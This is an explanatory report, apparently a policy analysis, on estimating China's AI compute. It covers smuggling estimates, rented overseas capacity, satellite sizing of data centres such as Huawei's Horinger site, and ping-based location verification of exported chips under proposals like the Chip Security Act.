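The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters supplied the evidence for both numbers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single deal for 2,000.

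From reports like these, Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without using these vendors. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through the vendors, and dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 144,000.

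The volume per vendor is the weakest input, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate to potential customers, and several may offer the same stock. Epoch AI had less reporting on the number of vendors for 2025, so it widened that range to 20–200. It also allowed for much larger sellers from April to July, while the US ban on the H20 was in force. The Financial Times reported that vendors sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through one company.

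The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion estimate by repeatedly drawing a value from each and taking an average that gives more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale median, because averaging two skewed distributions raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Five of the 12 cases are used as evidence for both estimates, and some of the Supermicro servers that the Financial Times often saw on sale may be the same ones as in the indictment. A cautious analyst could therefore reasonably quote the full span of the two estimates, 180,000 to 2.3 million, instead of the narrower 290,000 to 1.6 million.

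### Why three similar estimates are not three confirmations

Epoch AI's result is close to two earlier ones. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

| Median estimate, H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Cumulative |
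|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

For 2024, ChinaTalk uses Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 chips and counts each chip as one H100e. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS model to 103,000 H100e because about a third of the chips in it were older A100s. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2025 has 30 percent more chips than ChinaTalk's but 54 percent more compute, because Epoch AI assumes that more of them were B200s and similar models.

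These estimates agree partly because they use the same inputs. Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of vendors in 2024 and the volume per vendor from CNAS, and all three groups relied heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, for feedback. If reporters met unusually large sellers in 2024, all three estimates would be too high. One new case can also move all three. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro indictment.

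Besides using press reports, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces in 2024 and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, but this is weak support for the estimate of 140,000 because only some sellers on one of the three sites stated their stock. Grunewald and Fist also warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest deals would not appear online at all. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

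### When two countries' trade records disagree

Customs data are more useful as a check because they don't depend on what sellers tell reporters. The exporting and importing countries normally both record each shipment, and economists compare the two sets of records, known as mirror trade statistics. Juniewicz made this comparison for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026). China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

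Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters hid the goods or their destination from Malaysian customs while importers declared them in China, where selling the chips is legal. Malaysian officers have caught exporters hiding the goods. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure in October. Such false declarations keep the servers out of Malaysia's server export statistics.

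The difference may also have innocent explanations. Malaysia makes servers too, and some may reach China through other countries, which would create the same mismatch between origin and destination that affects Taiwanese records. TrendForce (2025) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and that a new Supermicro plant there could ship up to 5,000 racks a month. Until April 2025, servers that took such a route could legally have contained H20s. The two offices may also classify a part-built server differently. Freight and insurance, which usually appear only in the import value, add far too little to explain a sixfold difference.

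If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers, it would equal about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in Epoch AI's Supermicro figures, or 130,000 if the chips were all H100s at $25,000 each. That is between a fifth and just over a quarter of the 660,000. The trade data are compatible with Epoch AI's model, but equally with a total half as large. An analyst can't add the 180,000 to the 660,000, because the model is meant to include chips that went through Malaysia.

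Malaysia could settle part of the question by matching individual export declarations with China's import records. In November 2026 a deputy minister promised a review of AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The government is also working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

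### What procurement and shipping records add

C4ADS looked for individual transactions instead of national totals. It found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found trade records from 2023 to 2025 of 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

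At about $30,000 per chip, the price in the university contracts, the shipments would hold roughly 450 chips. Together, the two sets of records document about 500 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS considers its counts almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly and the university search covered only about six months. The records don't help much in estimating the size of the flow, but they are better evidence that restricted chips reached Chinese buyers than a seller's boast is. They also show that many of those buyers have ties to the state and its defence industry.

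Nvidia has changed its emphasis as smuggling cases have accumulated. In 2025 the company claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. By May 2026 a spokesperson was telling Gerut that Nvidia's own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. The spokesperson also called diversion "a recipe for failure", because Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems. The lack of support doesn't reduce the number of smuggled chips in China, though it may well reduce their value in large clusters. ChinaTalk thinks other engineers may be able to maintain them. The Chinese embassy accused the United States of abusing export controls.

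### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can use chips remotely without bringing them into China. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that they had remote access to 1.03 million H100e in other countries, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than its estimate for China's domestic production, legal imports or smuggling. The largest single source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

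Zakaria built the estimate from a range for each known project, including Tencent's and Alibaba's in Southeast Asia. He added ranges for rented capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, and then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. The multiplier serves the same purpose as Epoch AI's detection rate and has no firmer basis. He asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him.

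Adding the rented chips brought ChinaTalk's total for China to 2.8 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, reached almost the same total by estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its AI models. The two analysts did not compare results until they had finished, so their agreement is better evidence than the agreement between the smuggling estimates. But it supports only the total, which would be the same if smuggling were 300,000 higher and renting 300,000 lower.

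Most of this renting was probably legal. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. American rules restricted where a company could ship a chip, but not who could use it remotely. In June 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson defended the arrangement, telling reporters that running the world's cloud services on American hardware promoted national security (Fudzilla, 2025).

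The United States narrowed that freedom on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Total processing performance is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

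ChinaTalk's median is more than 1,300 times that limit, so the rule probably covers most of the compute in the estimate. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so the legality of some past rentals may be disputed.

### Whose compute is it?

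Whether rented chips belong in China's total depends on the purpose of the count. Under a treaty that limited the chips on each country's territory, the Johor cluster would count as Malaysia's. Inspectors would have to visit it there, and adding it to China's total would count the same chips twice. By territory, ChinaTalk's figure for China is about 1.8 million H100e. The 2.8 million total, which includes rented chips, is the better figure for estimating what Chinese companies can train or run.

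Rented compute is less convenient than owned compute, and it is less secure because the owner or the host government can cut off access. The chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so long-distance delays seem a weak reason for ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese companies can use rented compute for large training runs. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives in March 2025 and planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports.

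The quickest way to improve the estimate would be to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must. The Biden administration proposed such a rule for American cloud companies in January 2024, and ChinaTalk wants the government to put it into force. If the companies also reported how many chips those customers rented, the government could add up the reported numbers instead of relying on ChinaTalk's largest guess. The November rule creates some of the same pressure, since a supplier that has to know whether a data centre serves Chinese customers will start asking who its customers are.

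A customer's name is not enough, because the customer may be a subsidiary. In the hard-drive case, Tom's Hardware reported, the Chinese company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the Malaysian data centre later asked it to register locally. A useful rule would have to require the name of the ultimate parent, as the November rule does. It would also have to cover companies based outside the United States, including many of the smaller specialist cloud companies in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk considers Chinese use of such companies the least understood part of the estimate, and suggests making Nvidia report who uses the chips it sells them.

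## Finding and sizing data centres from satellite images

Large data centres are easier to find than chips, which are small and easy to move. A hundred thousand H100s turn roughly 100 megawatts of electricity into heat, and their cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts can therefore estimate a country's compute from its data centres, without starting from Huawei's secret chip output or smugglers' accounts to reporters.

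### From an address to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group begins its search by collecting company announcements, news stories, social media posts and entries in other databases, then looks for documents that give an address. American local governments post many of these documents online. An air quality permit is especially useful because a data centre normally needs one for its backup diesel generators, and the permit lists the number and power of the generators. In countries that publish fewer permits, analysts have to rely more on tenders, official ceremonies and local government notices.

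Sometimes analysts know only which county a data centre is in. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

Warehouses and factories can look much like data centres from above. To tell them apart, the analysts look for three features together: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In China, the substation is often inside a building, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

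The analysts then measure the cooling equipment. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on its type, size and fans. For example, one building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which implies a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to 211.7 megawatts using the industry's standard figures (3 gallons a minute per "ton" of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton).

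Two formulas turn cooling capacity into a number of chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the servers and network. The cooling overhead allows for the heat from lights and power supplies. A second overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for servers that don't use Nvidia chips. The site's compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rating in H100 equivalents (H100e).

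Analysts rarely know which chips are in a building. Epoch AI usually assumes they are the models the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. Because that assumption comes from estimates of chip sales, a chip count based on buildings is not fully independent of one based on supply.

The power estimate is easier to test than the chip estimate. In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

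An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet have no obvious fans outside.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

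Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works when the owner publishes little. Builders began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Two of the zones later gained enough cooling for AI, and the third did not. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of each building from details in later images:

| Date | Observation | Estimated capacity in use |
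|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 42 MW, 19,000 H100e |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1, but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it | No change |
| 12 May 2026 | Fans turning at Building 4, with cars parked in front | 87 MW, 41,000 H100e |
| 18 August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 170 MW, 81,000 H100e |

A still image can reveal a turning fan because many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. The blades move between recordings, which leaves coloured smears in the image. Vapour above a cooling tower also suggests that the tower is removing heat. Snow in a fan opening suggests that the chiller is off, since warm air would melt it. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* concludes from such snow that some chillers at Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei were off in December 2025.

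These signs show that a building is running, but not how much of its capacity is in use. At Horinger, only some of the fans had visible smears, but Epoch AI counted each building's full estimated capacity from the date it opened. Its estimate doubled between May and August because one building opened, though technicians may still have been installing servers inside. The opening dates are approximate because Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the site.

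Epoch AI expects Building 2 to bring Horinger's computing capacity to 104,000 H100 equivalents in late December 2026. The local government announced in September that the building's official acceptance filing was complete, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers.

For comparison, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger had about 7 percent of that compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but 18 percent of the power. This is mainly because Colossus 2's Nvidia B200 and B300 chips provide about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger's Ascends. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.48 million H100e, which puts Horinger at 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's compute.

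### How the answer moves if the chips are different

Epoch AI assumes that Horinger contains a mixture of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Its figures for other sites show how much computing power the same 170 megawatts would provide with different chips. For example, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, run by the data centre company VNET, has 123,000 H100e, more than Horinger.

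| Assumed chips | Site with that rate | H100e per MW | Compute from 170 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Zhangbei | 189 | 32,000 H100e |
| Ascend 950DT | Horinger, Building 6 (planned) | 274 | 47,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | Horinger | 476 | 81,000 H100e |
| Ascend 910C | Ulanqab | 557 | 95,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Colossus 2 | 1,184 | 201,000 H100e |

The highest figure is more than six times the lowest, a much larger spread than the likely error in the power estimate. Huawei probably wouldn't fill its own data centre with Nvidia chips, so the extremes are unlikely for Horinger. The realistic alternatives are other Ascend chips, which give a range of about 47,000 to 95,000 H100e. The 910C's 8-bit speed is also uncertain. If the chip is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, the estimate for Ulanqab would fall by half.

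The chip type is much less certain at Zhangbei, because Alibaba has used both American and Chinese chips. In June 2026 Epoch AI put the site at about 130,000 H100e. In July it cut the estimate to 32,000 but kept the same opening dates for the buildings, so the most likely reason is a new assumption about the chips. An analyst who had relied on the June figure would have overestimated the site's computing capacity fourfold, even after reading the images correctly.

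Empty racks are another source of error. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of each Horinger building by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, but Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than the district average. The estimate of 81,000 H100e would rise to 107,000 if every rack were in use and fall to 53,000 if only half were.

The same adjustment affects the forecast for Building 6, due in 2028. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerator cards, but Epoch AI counts 76,000, each worth about half an H100e, so it adds only about 37,000 H100e.

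Occupancy matters more in China than in the United States because chips may be scarcer than buildings there. Tom's Hardware reported on a 1-gigawatt data centre for the Chinese AI company Z.ai and argued that China can build a shell of that size much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. At Ulanqab's rate, and using ChinaTalk's rating of 0.77 H100e per 910C, a gigawatt of IT power would run about 720,000 910Cs. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025. An analyst who saw a gigawatt of new cooling equipment and assumed the building was full could wrongly count the equivalent of most of Huawei's 2025 shipments as installed there.

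### What images add to a company's word

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company and utility statements with images of two sites. One is a 100-megawatt data centre the developer Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month and the next showed that the foundations and frame were unfinished. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images also made its original opening date of mid-2025 look unrealistic. By April the company was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

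The other site is the original Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, one with 150 megawatts. The study inferred that a third, about the same size, would also supply 150 megawatts, which matched a later announcement by the utility. Images also helped to count the site's gas turbines. The company had permission for 15, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints it removed the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

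These cases involve known sites, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images much better for following construction than for finding data centres. It also doubts that images reveal much about activity once a building is finished, since parked cars show only that staff are present. Epoch AI's observations of fans and vapour reveal more, but they require sharp images and suitable weather. Analysts can identify the main features of a large site at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, but may need a resolution finer than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers. A recent image of that quality can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

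The study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, because its author had helped annotate the group's images. The method also does not look especially precise in the study, which gives Epoch AI's power estimates for Colossus as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

### How much of the world's compute Epoch AI has located

Epoch AI collects its site estimates in a public database. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the database launched with 13 American sites that had 2.5 million H100e, around 15 percent of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered worldwide. By the end of November 2026, it had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI now puts the database's coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

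Coverage of China is less complete. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 in Epoch's hub in September 2026. The hub now has at least three, at Horinger, Zhangbei and Ulanqab, with a combined 236,000 H100 equivalents. China's industry ministry counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 cards.

Globaia attributes the small number of Chinese sites to the limits of what outsiders can verify from open sources. Epoch AI's priorities probably contribute too. Epoch AI began with the United States and works mainly on the largest sites, although it accepts smaller ones abroad. A Chinese data centre missing from the hub may be hard to find, or Epoch AI may not have looked for it yet.

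### The smallest site a search is likely to find

How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, are mostly findable, and that detection becomes much harder below that. Their argument rests on what cooling equipment looks like at each scale:

| Size | Power | Typical cooling | Buildings with similar equipment |
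|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger ones |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data centre can fit on about 2,000 square metres. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings nine times that size have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller buildings do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A data centre with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container.

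Electricity records also make large data centres easier to find than small ones. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, though it could belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital. A steady load of 0.1 megawatts could belong to any of millions of businesses. An outsider would need the utility's cooperation to see the records.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tried out a program that identifies data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts and included a small university cluster. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's true limit could be well below 10.

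Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, and the perfect score means little without that number. If there were ten, the program could still miss up to 26 percent of such sites (at 95 percent confidence), and if there were 30, up to about 10 percent. They also don't give a false alarm rate. If a country had 50,000 large buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to rule out 500 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on one analysis and that a greater effort might find smaller sites.

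Ten megawatts corresponds to 10,000 H100e only for chips about as efficient as the H100. At Horinger's rate, 10,000 H100e need 21 megawatts, so a site full of Ascends would be easier to find than one with the same compute from newer Nvidia chips. As Chinese chips improve, more compute will fit below the limit. Some of the ministry's 52 facilities may already be below it, since 10,000 910Bs, or about 3,400 H100e, would need only 7 megawatts at Horinger's rate.

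A satellite search would probably find the 16,000 H100s needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, but it could easily miss the 4,000 that could do the same work in a year. Deliberate concealment makes detection even less likely, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### What images cannot show

Satellite images of a finished building don't show the chips inside. Images taken before the roof goes on may show from the foundations how many rows of racks the builders planned, but they don't identify the chips. The owner can also replace the servers later without changing the building's exterior.

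Satellite images don't show who owns or uses the chips in a data centre. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab but labels both guesses speculative. VNET runs the campus, and the contracts that would identify the chips' owner and user are private. Without them, an analyst cannot tell which company's compute has grown, even with a good estimate of the building's total.

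Workload is even harder to determine from satellite images, because the same servers can train a new model or run an old one, and both produce heat. Epoch AI notes that data centres' average power draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so even the amount of work varies in ways a daytime photograph won't capture. Power meters inside the site could record those changes, but only if the owner allowed them.

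Thermal images may help show whether a building is active. SatVu (2025), a British company, released a satellite image of heat from the cooling systems and substations at a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. Each pixel covered 3.5 metres, so analysts could distinguish large pieces of equipment but not small fans. SatVu launched a second thermal satellite in March 2026. With repeated images, analysts might spot a hall that has cooling equipment but no working servers, and so rely less on a district's average occupancy.

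Intelligence agencies can probably find and size data centres better than open researchers can. They have their own satellites and can photograph a suspicious site repeatedly without paying a supplier for each image. Intercepted communications may reveal who is ordering equipment, although the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the building, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. People may be the most useful source, because an electrician or purchasing manager can know which chips are in the racks and who is paying for them.

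## Checking where exported chips are

A satellite image of a data centre in Malaysia can't show whether the building still contains the Nvidia chips that a customer said it would keep there. The chips could provide some of that evidence, because many recent ones can send a signed message identifying themselves, and the time the message takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be. American policymakers want to use this check, which they call location verification, to enforce export controls. It would also help anyone estimating China's compute, who now has to guess how many chips sold to other countries were later moved to China.

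American authorities already track some shipments by simpler means. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) cites a Reuters report that officials had hidden tracking devices in servers they thought likely to end up in China. A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but agents have to pick the shipment in advance, and anyone who finds the device can remove it.

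### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based location verification uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. The server checks the signature against its record for that chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server also measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

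Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond a server waits for a chip's reply allows for at most 100 km between them. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. It could be in Malaysia, where its owner says it is, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away.

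A cautious verifier would use a looser limit, because radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A smuggler using them might get a reply from 1,500 km away in the same 10 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply would therefore still rule out Hainan, but a 15-millisecond reply would not.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly, because cables rarely run straight and busy network equipment delays messages. A chip 200 km away may take 10 milliseconds to reply instead of 2. A smuggler can also add delay but cannot remove it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be. If that area grows to include China, the verifier has a reason to investigate.

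Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that smugglers could route pings through proxy networks or disable them. A proxy in Malaysia can hide a chip's internet address, but if the chip is in China, the message still has to travel there and back, and the proxy can't remove that delay. Disabling the reply is a more serious problem because it prevents the check from locating the chip.

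Replies to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Singapore and Penang are about 600 km apart. If a chip replies to a server in each city within 4 milliseconds, it must be in an area around Kuala Lumpur about 200 km wide and 530 km long. That rules out China, but the area includes part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, so the two replies don't prove that the chip is in Malaysia.

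*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that users close to a restricted country may need unusually accurate location checks. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, even assuming signals travel no faster than light in fibre. That leaves little time for the chip to sign anything. The verifier could subtract a standard signing time, but if it subtracted 5 milliseconds and a smuggler could sign instantly, the chip could be 500 km farther away than it seemed. A safer design times only a very simple exchange and has the chip sign a record of it afterwards.

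### Keys, registries and servers

The secret key has to stay in the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could load it onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would then give fast, correctly signed replies while the chip ran in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, warns that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. It proposes identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. The method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. A working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, some held by people trying to fool it.

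The verifier also needs a registry that lists every chip, its owner and its intended location. Without one, nobody would notice that a chip had stopped replying. The registry must stay current when chips change hands, which often happens more than once before they reach a data centre.

The servers needed for location verification would be relatively easy to set up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. Nvidia's chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so the company would only have to update their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that setting up and running such a scheme would probably cost less than $1 million, which is roughly the price of one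 eight-chip H200 server in mainland China.

### Reading the chips that don't reply

Suppose Nvidia has registered 1 million chips in Southeast Asia and 960,000 of them reply too quickly to be in China. If the keys are secure, at most 40,000 of the registered chips can have been smuggled there. Epoch AI had to guess the fraction of smuggling that investigators detect, but an analyst could use this limit instead for these chips.

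The true number would probably be well below 40,000, because chips also stop replying when they break, sit in storage or lose their network connection. Some secure data centres have no internet connection. If 1 percent of the million were offline for such reasons, investigators would have 10,000 false leads. The pattern of missing replies would help them identify smuggling, since failures affect a few chips at every customer, while a smuggler usually diverts a whole order. Investigators should visit a buyer if 2,000 of its chips all stop replying in the same week.

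Pings can't locate chips in storage, because a chip that is switched off can't reply. This is a serious gap, since about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. It would also be hard to tell from pings when those chips crossed into mainland China, because Shenzhen is just over the border and the extra distance would add only a fraction of a millisecond to the reply time.

### CSET's comparison of methods

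The most thorough public comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report covers five categories of methods, one of which, geolocation, has three main types. To pass, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
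|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site and check the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellite signals give the position | No |
| Geolocation by network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
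| Geolocation by ping | Reply times limit the distance | Yes |

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026), Feldgoise explained that all the methods that failed were weak on security, and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy. An owner could, for example, film the same servers twice or feed a GPS receiver false signals. GPS is more precise than pings, but this helps little if the owner can falsify the location.

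Feldgoise and his colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for the two methods that passed, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The 10 million scenarios are variations on one model, so they would share any mistake in its structure. But the result makes sense because a network of servers costs about the same however many chips it checks. A $1 million network would cost $1 per chip to check a million chips and 20 cents per chip to check 5 million, while the cost of inspections would rise because inspectors would have to make more visits. CSET expects the system to cost more than the IAPS figure and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends pings for routine checks and inspections to follow up leads.

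CSET also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. Leads are useful only if somebody follows them up. BIS, the American export control agency, has a small budget and outdated technology, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

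CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia is developing its own version, which would measure delays to servers that Nvidia runs, so the company would be looking for evidence that its own customers had broken the rules.

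### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

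Companies could comply with the bill through inspections or their own attestations instead of location pings from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which of these methods to accept. An attestation is only a declaration by the party under suspicion, so the law's value depends heavily on which methods the department accepts. CSET would let companies choose among methods that meet its four criteria during a test period. BIS could then make the best one mandatory.

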